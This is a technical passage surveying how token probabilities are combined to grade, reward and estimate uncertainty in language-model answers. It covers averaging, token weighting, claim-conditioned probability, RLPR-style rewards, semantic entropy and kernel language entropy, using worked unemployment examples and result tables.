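The geometric mean of T token probabilities is the T-th root of their product, or 1 divided by the perplexity. In a three-token output, raising the first token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but adds only 0.013 to the arithmetic mean. A grader should use a score that changes this little when the unlikely token is a harmless synonym.

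Averaging token probabilities can hide an error, because the unlikely token may be the wrong one. Suppose an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, and one decisive token drops to 0.001. The product falls 900-fold, from 0.35 to 0.00039, and the geometric mean falls from 0.90 to 0.46, but the arithmetic mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.81. A single token can't change the arithmetic mean of T probabilities by more than 1/T, however wrong it is.

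Averaging token probabilities can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose an answer with an error has nine tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.001, while a paraphrase of the correct answer has seven tokens at 0.9 and three slightly unusual ones at 0.3. The paraphrase has a product about 33 times higher (0.013 against 0.00039) but a lower average (0.72 against 0.81). This makes averaging a poor way to grade answers, because errors often change one word while paraphrases tend to change several.

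The unemployment example shows a milder version of the problem. Suppose each word is one token, with these probabilities, which give the same string probabilities as before:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unemployment fell in May" (reference) | 0.5, 0.35, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| "Joblessness declined in May" (paraphrase) | 0.005, 0.35, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.0014 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
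| "Unemployment rose in May" (error) | 0.5, 0.15, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Averaging reduces the ratio of the error's score to the paraphrase's from 43 to 1.14, but the error still scores higher. It also reduces the ratio of the reference's score to the error's from 2.3 to 1.08. Averaging brings all three scores closer together without using any information about which words are synonyms.

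### Weighting tokens by their importance

Nearly all of the paraphrase's lost probability comes from "joblessness", a word that hardly matters because the question is already about unemployment. A score that gave most of the weight to the verb would avoid most of the loss.

Two methods from 2023 and 2024 work this way. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, puts them under one formula, which amounts to

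log score = Σ w_t × log P(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where w_t is the weight of token t and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the geometric mean.

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) weights each token by how much the meaning changes when that token is removed, using a small model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original. In one example, the answer to a question about the ratio of mass to volume is "density of an object". The token "of" had very high uncertainty, although "density" is the word that answers the question. In a larger sample of answers, most tokens had little relevance to the meaning, and together they accounted for most of the negative log-likelihood.

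*MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) takes the question into account when weighting tokens. Bakman and colleagues mask one phrase at a time and give the question, the full answer and the masked answer to a classifier that Bulian and colleagues had trained to judge whether one answer can replace another. A phrase is important if the masked answer no longer passes. If the question is which planet is called the Red Planet, most of the weight in "Mars is the Red Planet" should go to "Mars". Half of the total weight depends on importance, and the other half is spread equally over all tokens. To save time, Bakman and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model to assign all the importance values in one run.

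Suppose the classifier finds that only the verb matters in the unemployment answers. If the verb gets all the weight, the reference and the paraphrase both score 0.35 and the error scores 0.15, so the paraphrase correctly ranks above the error. With the half-and-half weights of MARS, the reference scores 0.46, the paraphrase 0.26 and the error 0.27. The paraphrase falls just below the error because the low probability of "joblessness" still counts towards its score.

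Weighting does harm when the important word is also rare. In "Unemployment abated in May", the verb gives the answer but might have a probability of only 0.001. Putting all the weight on it gives a score of 0.001, far below the 0.15 for "rose". The weights determine how much each token counts, but they don't show why its probability is low.

Token weighting brought modest gains when Duan and colleagues tested it on four chat models and two sets of questions, averaging over five sampled answers per question. Its mean ROC-AUC was 0.678, against 0.675 for plain negative log-likelihood and 0.644 for the length-normalised version. The length-normalised version is the fairest comparison, because token weighting also removes the effect of length, but plain negative log-likelihood did almost as well as token weighting. A different technique in the same paper, which compares the sampled answers with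 one another, reached 0.727. Adding token weights to it lowered the average slightly, to 0.724, though it helped on some older base models.

The correctness test is also flawed. An answer counted as correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, was above 0.5. By this rule, "Unemployment rose in May" is correct, with a score of 0.75, and "Joblessness declined in May" is wrong, with exactly 0.5. Results based on these labels can't show whether a score built from token probabilities separates paraphrases from errors.

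Bakman and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade the answers, a method less tied to wording. When they scored a single answer, their weights raised ROC-AUC by an average of 0.028 and at most 0.058 across five models and three question sets. Combined with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, the weights added at most 0.015. On 415 medical questions, the weights raised the single-answer ROC-AUC only from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical answers need explanations several sentences long, which probability-based scores may handle badly.

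Performance also depends on which token in a phrase receives the phrase's weight. The name "Shakespeare", for example, splits into "Shake" and "-speare", and the second token is almost certain after the first. In a further test of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, the researchers found a ROC-AUC of 0.702 without any weighting, 0.699 when they gave each phrase's weight to its most certain token, and 0.751 when they gave it to the least certain token.

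MARS showed less benefit in a later test. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), it had a ROC-AUC of 0.626 on one benchmark with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 0.618 for plain sequence probability, each with a margin of about 0.007. MARS had worse calibration, with an average error of 0.45 against 0.29. This is not surprising, because its weights add up to 1, which makes the score a weighted geometric mean of the token probabilities. That mean is usually much higher than the probability of the whole answer. In the unemployment example, the reference has a probability of 0.14 and a MARS score of 0.46.

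### Pooling words that make the same claim

A model choosing the verb after "Unemployment" may split its probability between "fell" and "rose", which is uncertainty about the facts, or between "fell" and "declined", which is only uncertainty about wording. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) adds a third kind, uncertainty about what to discuss next. For example, a biography might continue with the year someone graduated or the subject they studied, and neither choice makes the text less accurate.

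Their measure, Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), keeps only the doubt about the facts. For each word in an answer, it works as follows:

1. List the most probable alternatives at that position.
2. Substitute each alternative for the original word, and compare the two texts up to that point with an entailment model, a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral.
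3. Add up the probabilities of the original word and of all alternatives whose text entails the original text.
4. Divide by the same sum plus the probabilities of the alternatives that contradict the original text.

The calculation excludes neutral alternatives, on the assumption that they begin a different kind of claim. A claim's score is the product of its words' scores.

Suppose that after "Unemployment" the model gives these probabilities:

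| Next word | Probability | Compared with "fell" |
|---|---|---|
| "fell" | 0.35 | Same claim |
| "declined" | 0.14 | Same claim |
| "dropped" | 0.07 | Same claim |
| "rose" | 0.15 | Contradiction |
| "increased" | 0.09 | Contradiction |
| "in" | 0.20 | Neutral |

The CCP of "fell" is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70, and the CCP of "rose" is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30. These happen to equal the meaning probabilities in the original example. If the entailment model also classifies "Joblessness" as equivalent to "Unemployment", and the verbs after it have similar probabilities, the paraphrase scores 0.70 too. Unlike averaging and weighting, pooling can therefore score the paraphrase as high as the reference and clearly above the error. It can do so even for "abated", if the entailment model treats that word as equivalent to "fell".

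This depends on the entailment model judging unfinished sentences correctly. Duan and colleagues checked entailment judgements by hand for long answers to 120 questions and found about 36.7% of them undesirable. Those judgements compared whole answers, which may be harder than judging a one-word swap, but the result is still a reason for caution.

A shortcut in CCP introduces another weakness. Fadeeva and colleagues give every function word a score of 1, and they identify function words using a list of very common words from the NLTK software library. That list includes "not", "up" and "down", so in "Unemployment went up in May", the decisive word "up" would count as certain, whatever probability the model gave it.

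Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies written by seven models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and checked its warnings against those of an automatic fact-checker that looks claims up in an external source. They report that CCP performed much better than the probability-based scores they compared it with. In a biography of Madonna, for instance, CCP flagged an incorrect number of awards, while strict likelihood flagged a true claim.

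*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores that use token probabilities on two benchmarks covering 16 models and English, French, German and Spanish. CCP was the best overall, but on average only about 69% of its most confident warnings were right, counting warnings up to the point where it had found a fifth of the false claims. Running the entailment model could take longer than generating the answer, and the scores were considerably less accurate outside English.

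Their own method replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. It treats two tokens as contradictory if they tend to appear next to the same neighbors, like "699" and "499" in a price, and as compatible if they don't. It computes an entropy that is high only when the model divides its probability among contradictory tokens. The method was at least eight times as fast as methods that use an entailment model and came a close second overall. Its most confident warnings were right 78% of the time.

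Synonyms also share neighbors, so "fell" and "declined" could count as contradictory. Dentan and colleagues checked 100 pairs of synonyms and found that they scored as substantially more compatible than other pairs of related words. This result is reassuring about the average pair, but it doesn't rule out trouble with verbs like "fell", "declined" and "rose", which all fit into the same sentences.

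These methods pool probabilities only at one position in one sentence. "Fewer people were out of work" is a good answer to the question about unemployment, but it doesn't line up word by word with "Unemployment fell", so its probability contributes little or nothing to the score. Pooling also can't catch errors in which the model is confident.

### Using the reference's probability as a training reward

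Averaging has had more influence in training than in grading. VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, rewards reasoning by the likelihood of the reference answer given that reasoning, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. RLPR uses the average of those probabilities instead. In RLPR the model also writes its own answer, which the training program replaces with the reference answer before computing the reward.

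So neither method scores a paraphrase. Suppose the model reasons correctly about unemployment and concludes "Joblessness declined in May". The reward depends on how probable the reference answer, "Unemployment fell in May", is after the same reasoning, not on the model's own sentence. This avoids penalizing correct answers for unusual wording. But if the reasoning pointed to a fall and the model then wrote "rose", RLPR would reward the whole response, including the wrong answer. Such slips are probably uncommon, because the reasoning usually more or less states the answer beforehand.

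Wording still matters indirectly. Reasoning that ends with "so unemployment fell" presumably makes the reference more probable than reasoning that ends with "so joblessness declined", because models tend to repeat words they have just used. This difference affects only one or two of the reference's tokens, so averaging should reduce it.

Yu and colleagues tested how well the reward identifies correct responses. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, had people mark them as right or wrong, and kept 50 prompts from a general dataset and 50 from a mathematical one, choosing only prompts with both right and wrong responses. They ranked the responses to each prompt by reward and computed the ROC-AUC. On the general prompts, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a specially trained verifier model 0.69. Yu and colleagues report that their reward scored at least 20% higher than the verifier,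 which means at least about 0.83 if the percentage is relative, or 0.89 if it is in percentage points. On the mathematical prompts, the rule-based checker scored 0.95 and the verifier 0.92, which left little room for improvement.

This result is much better than what Zenn and Geiping found for likelihood among responses to one question, where the correlations were scattered around zero. The difference makes sense because RLPR scores a reference that someone has already marked as correct, while Zenn and Geiping scored whatever the model had written. A grader without a reference can't use the RLPR score.

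With only 50 prompts per dataset, the exact figures are uncertain. The comparison also favors a graded score over a yes-or-no check, whose ROC-AUC depends on the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong ones. A rule that accepted 22% of the right answers and no wrong ones would get only 0.61. It would miss many correct paraphrases, but every response it accepted would be correct.

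In training, RLPR's reward did about as well as checking answers. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based checker, 52.0% with a verifier model and 49.4% with VeriFree. In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues had found that VeriFree did about as well as a verifier model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions, the largest model they trained scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier, while the smallest scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier.

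### Is averaging necessary?

The most striking evidence for averaging comes from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues replaced it with sequence likelihood. Accuracy dropped from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, which tests the application of theorems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems.

These losses are too large to be explained only by the average being a better measure of correctness. Before any training, the same model scored 41.4% and 37.6%, so training with likelihood made it worse. Zhou and colleagues' VeriFree also uses likelihood, yet it reached 47.6% and 49.0% in Yu and colleagues' own comparison. One difference is that Zhou and colleagues train only on reference answers shorter than seven tokens, for which the product is less likely to be tiny. The RLPR paper also uses "likelihood" for both the product and its T-th root, so it is unclear which version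 failed.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues later compared the rewards directly. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with short answers and, separately, on proofs and general instructions with long answers. These are some of their results for Llama 3.2 3B. They show accuracy for the short answers in MATH, a set of competition problems, and the average log-probability per token of the reference for the proofs, where closer to zero is better.

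| Training reward | MATH, most probable tokens | MATH, sampled answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.1% | 10.8% | −1.287 |
| Check of a sampled answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | – |
| Product of probabilities | 44.2% | 41.4% | −1.286 |
| Average probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | −1.116 |
| Log-likelihood | 43.3% | 34.7% | −1.112 |
| No reward, fine-tuning on the references without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | −1.113 |

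On short answers, the product did as well as the average. When the models generated the most probable token at each step, accuracy under the two rewards differed by no more than one percentage point for either model on either set of mathematics problems. The 22-point losses in the RLPR experiment did not appear here. On long answers, the model learned nothing from the product, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded that log-likelihood was the only reward that performed well in every setting.

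All attempts at one question share the same reference, so the product of its token probabilities, the product's T-th root and the product's logarithm rank them identically. These three rewards differ only in how far apart they score the attempts, which partly explains why the average is essential in one paper and unnecessary in the other.

Suppose the reference has a probability of 0.000001 after one attempt, 0.0001 after a second and 0.1 after a third. If the reward is this probability, which is the product of the token probabilities, the first two rewards are practically equal and the model learns only from the third attempt. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the rewards are −13.8, −9.2 and −2.3, so the second attempt gets substantial credit for being better than the first. With long references, the product is close to zero for every attempt. A 300-token proof with an average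 log-probability of −1.287 per token has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶⁸, which is too small to provide a useful training signal.

The training algorithm may explain why the product had no effect in one paper and did damage in the other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts, so tiny differences in reward stay tiny. RLPR appears to use GRPO, which also divides by the spread of the rewards. If seven of eight attempts give the reference a probability of 0.00001 and the eighth gives it 0.0001, this division gives the eighth exactly the same credit as if it were the only correct answer. The model would then be learning from differences that mean very little. This explanation fits both results, but neither paper tested it.

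Averaging token probabilities, unlike taking the logarithm of their product, can change how outputs are ranked. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9 have a higher average than 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but a far lower product. The human-marked test is better evidence for the average than the training experiment is, because ROC-AUC depends only on ranking. The logarithm would have scored the same as the product on that test, but Yu and colleagues report that the average did better than likelihood on both datasets.

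The log-likelihood reward performed worst of the rewards when the model sampled its answers, apparently because it encourages a model to keep some probability on every plausible answer. On proofs, it only matched ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning, and the model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9. Average probability scored almost the same, at −1.116 against −1.112 for log-likelihood. The long-answer tests measured the log-probability of the reference, which is what the log-likelihood reward is designed to increase. They don't show whether the model's own proofs became more correct, or whether the reward scores differently worded proofs fairly.

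### Rewarding answers other than the reference

A direct way to loosen these rewards is to accept more than one reference. For mathematics, Zhou and colleagues built a set of equivalent answers to each training problem by sampling answers from a stronger model and keeping those that a checking program marked correct. A small model trained on these sets did slightly better on four mathematics tests than one trained on single references. This gain may be a poor guide to other subjects, because a sentence has many more equivalent forms than a number such as 8/5.

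Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, try to reward other answers without listing them. They argue that RLPR makes models stick too closely to the reference's wording. Let r(y*) be the average token probability of the reference after the model's reasoning, and r(y) that of the model's own answer. Define the shortfall as

Δ = max(r(y*) − r(y), 0)

The reward is then 0.99 × r(y*), plus a bonus of 0.01 × Δ if Δ is at most a tenth of r(y*). The bonus therefore goes to answers slightly less probable than the reference. The idea is that if the reasoning makes the reference and another answer almost equally probable, the two probably agree.

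The method doesn't check that they do. In the unemployment table, the reference averages 0.66, so the limit for Δ is 0.066. The error "Unemployment rose in May" falls short by 0.05 and earns the bonus, while the paraphrase "Joblessness declined in May" falls short by 0.12 and doesn't. Good reasoning should prevent this by lowering the probability of "rose", but the method has no other safeguard.

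Some of the reported improvements are nevertheless large. For Qwen2.5-7B, DARL beat RLPR by an average of 9.5 points over seven tests of logic, programming and writing, and adding the bonus to VeriFree gained 1.2 points on the same tests. Over six reasoning benchmarks, DARL beat RLPR by an average of 1.3 points, but most of that gain came from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 16.3% to 23.3%. Without AIME 2024, the average gain would be 0.2 points.

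It is hard to say how much of the 9.5 points comes from tolerance for other wordings. The bonus is never more than a thousandth of the reference's average probability, which seems very small for such an effect. The results also followed no clear pattern when Huang and colleagues varied the bonus's weight. On three of the tests, the average was 59.2% with no bonus, 62.6% with a weight of 0.01, 60.2% with 0.05 and 61.3% with 0.10. Some of this variation is probably noise.

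To measure the effect on paraphrases, Huang and colleagues also had another model reword the reference answers. They checked 2,000 of the reworded answers by hand and found them all valid. During training, the model gave both the original and reworded references a higher average log-probability under DARL than under RLPR. This could happen because the model learned that the paraphrases were equivalent to the references, or because it spread probability more widely across answers in general. Scoring reworded wrong answers too would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the comparison included only correct answers.

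## Adding up probability over answers that mean the same

Pooling alternatives at one position in a sentence misses paraphrases with a different structure, such as "Fewer people were out of work". Another method, which departs further from strict likelihood, is to sample several whole answers from the model and add up the probabilities of those that mean the same thing. The wordings come from the samples, so nobody has to write a list of paraphrases.

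### How semantic entropy works

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Entropy is the average of −log P over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Semantic entropy takes meanings as the outcomes, in four steps:

1. Sample N answers to the question, usually ten.
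2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group, using an entailment model that also sees the question. If each answer entails the other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and divide by the total for all the samples. The result is the group's share.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares.

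With P(c | q) as the share of group c for question q, the formula is

SE(q) = −Σ P(c | q) log P(c | q), summed over the groups c

Some commercial models don't reveal probabilities. For these, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability of group c as n_c / N, where n_c is the number of the N sampled answers in that group.

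Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to the unemployment question. Nine mean that unemployment fell and one means that it rose. If we count them as ten separate strings with a share of 0.1 each, the entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If we group them into two meanings with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. The first figure is the maximum for ten samples and would suggest that the model was completely uncertain, while the second is low because nine of the ten answers agree.

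Wording can still affect the version that uses probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues replace each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Suppose the nine correct answers are as unusual as "Joblessness declined in May", with a geometric mean of 0.19, and the wrong one is "Unemployment rose in May", with 0.49. The share of "fell" is then 78% instead of 90%. With plain sequence likelihoods it would be 17%. Counting avoids this problem because probable wordings already appear more often in the samples. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the two versions performed about equally well.

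### Agreement on a wrong answer

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it measures how much the answers agree and not whether they are correct. If nine answers wrongly say that unemployment rose and one correctly says that it fell, the entropy is still 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. They do not aim to detect errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them in training, such as common misconceptions.

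Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, try to catch such errors. In their example, nine of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. Their method represents each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and raises the uncertainty score if the main group is loose or poorly supported. Here the score rises from 0.55 to 0.62, above the cutoff of 0.58, so the system abstains. But the adjustment uses only the positions and group sizes of the answers. Nine answers of "Canberra" and one of "Sydney" would probably get a similar score, and the system would then withhold a correct answer.

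A model's internal state may indicate uncertainty that its answers do not show. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a small Qwen model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, although its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

Semantic entropy also has one value per question, so "Joblessness declined in May" and "Unemployment rose in May", sampled for the same question, get the same value. To choose between them, a system has to compare their groups' shares, which estimate the class totals in the ideal rule of Wiegreffe and colleagues. The ROC-AUC figures below show how well a score separates questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, so they don't test that choice.

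In early tests, semantic entropy did better on that task than entropy over strings. Using a 30-billion-parameter model from 2022, Kuhn and colleagues measured a ROC-AUC of 0.83 on TriviaQA for semantic entropy, against 0.80 for length-normalised entropy over strings. Ten sampled answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings for questions the model got right and 3.9 for questions it got wrong. Farquhar and colleagues later reported averages of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings across 30 combinations of models and question sets.

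### Answers that differ in detail

The entropy is too high if the grouping separates paraphrases and too low if it merges different answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 grouping decisions by hand on each of two question sets and found about 93% and 95% correct. At a high sampling temperature, which produced many nonsensical answers, grouping accuracy fell to 61%.

Answers can be hard to group when some are more detailed than others. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some sampled answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. Including the question in the comparison lets "Paris" entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it doesn't let "1998" entail "1 October 1998".

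For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This accepts differences in detail, but the resulting relation isn't transitive. Suppose three samples say that a bridge opened "in May", "on 3 May" and "on 9 May". The first matches both of the others, which contradict each other. The groups then depend on the rule and sometimes on the order of comparison:

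| Rule | Groups | Entropy by counting |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment both ways | Three separate answers | 1.10 |
| Looser rule, starting with "in May" | All three together | 0 |
| Looser rule, starting with "on 3 May" | "On 3 May" with "in May"; "on 9 May" alone | 0.64 |
| Looser rule, joining all linked answers | All three together | 0 |

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) groups all answers that are linked, even indirectly, because an LLM's similarity judgements may not be transitive. The order of comparison then doesn't affect the groups, but one vague answer can merge two contradictory ones. *VISTA* (2026) also groups linked answers, after telling the judge to ignore differences in detail and compare only the core claims. That instruction would help in the BSkyB case, but it could also encourage links through vague answers like "in May".

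*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) requires equivalence to be transitive and uses spectral clustering, which groups answers by the overall pattern of their links, to compensate for a judge's mistakes. But in the bridge example, the judge has made no mistake under the looser rule. Transitivity fails because "in May" is compatible with two incompatible dates. The three answers count as one if the question asks for the month, but not if it asks for the date, so no fixed rule about entailment can be right for both questions.

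### Similarity by degrees

Another way to handle partial matches is to give up strict groups. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Kernel Language Entropy* (KLE). An entailment model compares each pair of answers in both directions. In their main version, each direction adds 1 to the pair's weight for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and 0 for a contradiction. Let W be the matrix of these weights and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Then

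K = exp(−t(D − W)), rescaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1

KLE = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, summed over the eigenvalues λᵢ of K

The number t controls the degree to which similar answers count as one. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case, in which K has a separate block for each group and no links between blocks.

With only two answers and t = 0.3, the two measures compare as follows:

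| Relation between the answers | Weight | Semantic entropy by counting | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| One entails the other, the reverse is neutral | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Neutral both ways | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction both ways | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

"In May" and "on 3 May" belong in the second row, so KLE scores them as more similar than two contradictory dates. Perfect agreement doesn't give a value of zero here, but that doesn't affect ranking.

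KLE assumes that related answers imply less uncertainty, which isn't always reasonable. Nikitin and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", and argue that it should count as less uncertain than a model whose answers are unrelated. But if the question has only one right answer, at least one of these names is wrong, however similar the two men are. Nikitin and colleagues also mention that relatedness in the broad sense includes opposites, such as "fell" and "rose". The weights above avoid this problem by giving contradictions zero, but another measure of similarity might not.

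In the KLE paper's experiments, KLE generally did better than semantic entropy across 60 combinations of models and question sets. For Llama 2 70B Chat, KLE raised ROC-AUC from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

### Training a model to recognise the same fact

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that researchers have been improving the wrong part of these methods. New methods mostly change the formula that combines the comparisons, while borrowing the tool that makes the comparisons from some other task. They tested three such tools on pairs of answers, and compared them with an encoder (a model that produces embeddings) of their own:

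| Pair of answers | Existing tool | Score should be | Existing tool's score | New encoder's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Entailment model | High | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full correct sentence and bare reference | Entailment model | High | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Same sentence with the key fact changed | General sentence encoder | Low | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same ending | Language model's internal state | Low | 0.87 | 0.35 |

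The entailment model has the BSkyB problem because one extra detail in the longer answer blocks entailment in one direction. The general encoder has the opposite problem because it rates two sentences about the same topic as similar even when they contradict each other.

To train the new encoder, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama 3.1 8B, and an LLM judge marked them against the references. Each training example has two correct answers, a and b, and an incorrect answer w to the same question. Training minimises

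max(0, sim(a, w) − sim(a, b) + 0.2)

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings. The encoder therefore learns to place correct answers closer to each other than to a wrong one. Since w usually shares the topic and often the sentence structure, the encoder has to rely on the fact that answers the question. When Hoche and colleagues took the wrong answers from other questions instead, the average ROC-AUC of one method fell from 0.759 to 0.705.

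The encoder was tested on 18 combinations of models and question sets not used in its training, half of them with images. It raised the average ROC-AUC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 and that of KLE from 0.677 to 0.756. The original semantic entropy had done worse than the average entropy of the token probabilities in a single answer, which scored 0.640. With the encoder, 120 of 126 comparisons improved, and the time for comparing answers fell from over a second per question to about 0.03 seconds.

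These results support the claim that comparison is the weak point, but they probably make entailment look worse than it has to be. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief sentence and mostly used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length and used a much smaller entailment model, so the answers varied more in detail and the judge was weaker. Both differences could help explain why semantic entropy scored 0.610 in their study and 0.790 in the earlier one. A fairer test would include a strong LLM judge told to ignore irrelevant detail.

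The training also treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent. This works well for the month when the bridge opened, because the encoder learns to group "in May" with "on 3 May", but badly for "Name a planet", where "Mars" and "Venus" are both correct but different. The training does not include pairs of different wrong answers that the encoder should keep apart. Hoche and colleagues give only one example of the encoder grouping wrong answers that agree. Two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France had a similarity of 0.980, compared with 0.975 for the same sentences with Paris.

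Semantic entropy still needs a cutoff to turn the similarities into groups, and Hoche and colleagues used 0.5. Raising it to 0.7 improved the version that counts samples from 0.724 to 0.751. But at 0.7, the average pair of a full sentence and a bare reference, with a similarity of 0.57, would count as two different answers. The cutoff that detects errors best may therefore not group answers most accurately.

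### Grouping by distance alone

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose encoder without retraining it on answers. The method embeds each answer together with its question, then groups the embeddings by K-medoids, which picks K of the answers as centres and assigns the rest to the nearest one. It tries different values of K, rejects any grouping that contains a loose group, and chooses among the others by how compact and well separated the groups are. An advantage is that a person can inspect the central answer of each group.

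This method treats answers as equivalent if their embeddings are close. Hoche and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.91 for contradictory sentences, although with a different encoder, so "Unemployment fell in May" and "Unemployment rose in May" could easily end up in one group.

The method can also split answers that mean the same. Its search starts at K = 2, and it puts all the answers in one group only if their embeddings are practically identical. Ten different paraphrases of "Unemployment fell in May" would normally form at least two groups, so the method can't recognise complete agreement when the wording varies.

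Raveendran and colleagues report results competitive with entailment-based grouping on five question sets. They used four models from 2023 and early 2024. They tuned the limits on looseness and the number of groups separately for each model and question set, which requires answers already marked as right or wrong.

### Meanings that ten samples miss

Even with perfect grouping, ten samples underestimate entropy on average because they miss some meanings. If a model gives one meaning a probability of 50% and ten others 5% each, each of those ten has a 60% chance of not appearing, so about six will typically be missing. The entropy of ten samples also can't exceed 2.30 nats, however many meanings the model might produce.

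McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, using five models and four question sets. They treated semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and found that the counting version, computed from ten samples, was too low on average.

One correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey missed. If f of the groups contain only one answer, the estimated coverage is C = 1 − f/N, the share of the model's probability that belongs to meanings already seen. With p as a group's share of the samples, the corrected entropy is

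−Σ Cp log(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)^N), summed over the groups

The denominator gives extra weight to rare meanings to make up for other rare ones that the sample missed. In the nine-to-one example, C is 0.9 and the estimated entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.53.

McCabe and colleagues modified this correction with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on entailment probabilities. For Gemma 2 9B on BioASQ, the mean squared error was 1.64 without correction, 0.96 with the ecological correction and 0.78 with theirs. Their version had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. These errors are measured against the 100-sample value, which still depends on how answers are grouped. If the grouping separates short answers from long ones with the same meaning, that value is too high, and a correction that comes closer to it isn't necessarily closer to the model's real uncertainty.

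The bias may do less harm when detecting errors, which requires only a good ranking. McCabe and colleagues found that an estimate of the number of meanings, without any entropy calculation, detected wrong answers at least as well as many more complicated methods. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another correction for small samples, and notes that samples of about ten answers remain typical because generating and classifying more takes too much computation.

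### Comparison with cheaper scores

A 2026 study tested whether all this sampling is worthwhile. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared methods on twelve models that take images as well as text, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and five benchmarks. One cheap alternative was P(true), in which the model sees its own answer and the score is the probability it gives to "True". Another was the highest entropy of the next-token probabilities at any position in a second answer, generated at a temperature of 1. These are the average ROC-AUC values, with costs relative to generating one answer:

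| Method | Cost | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| KLE, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

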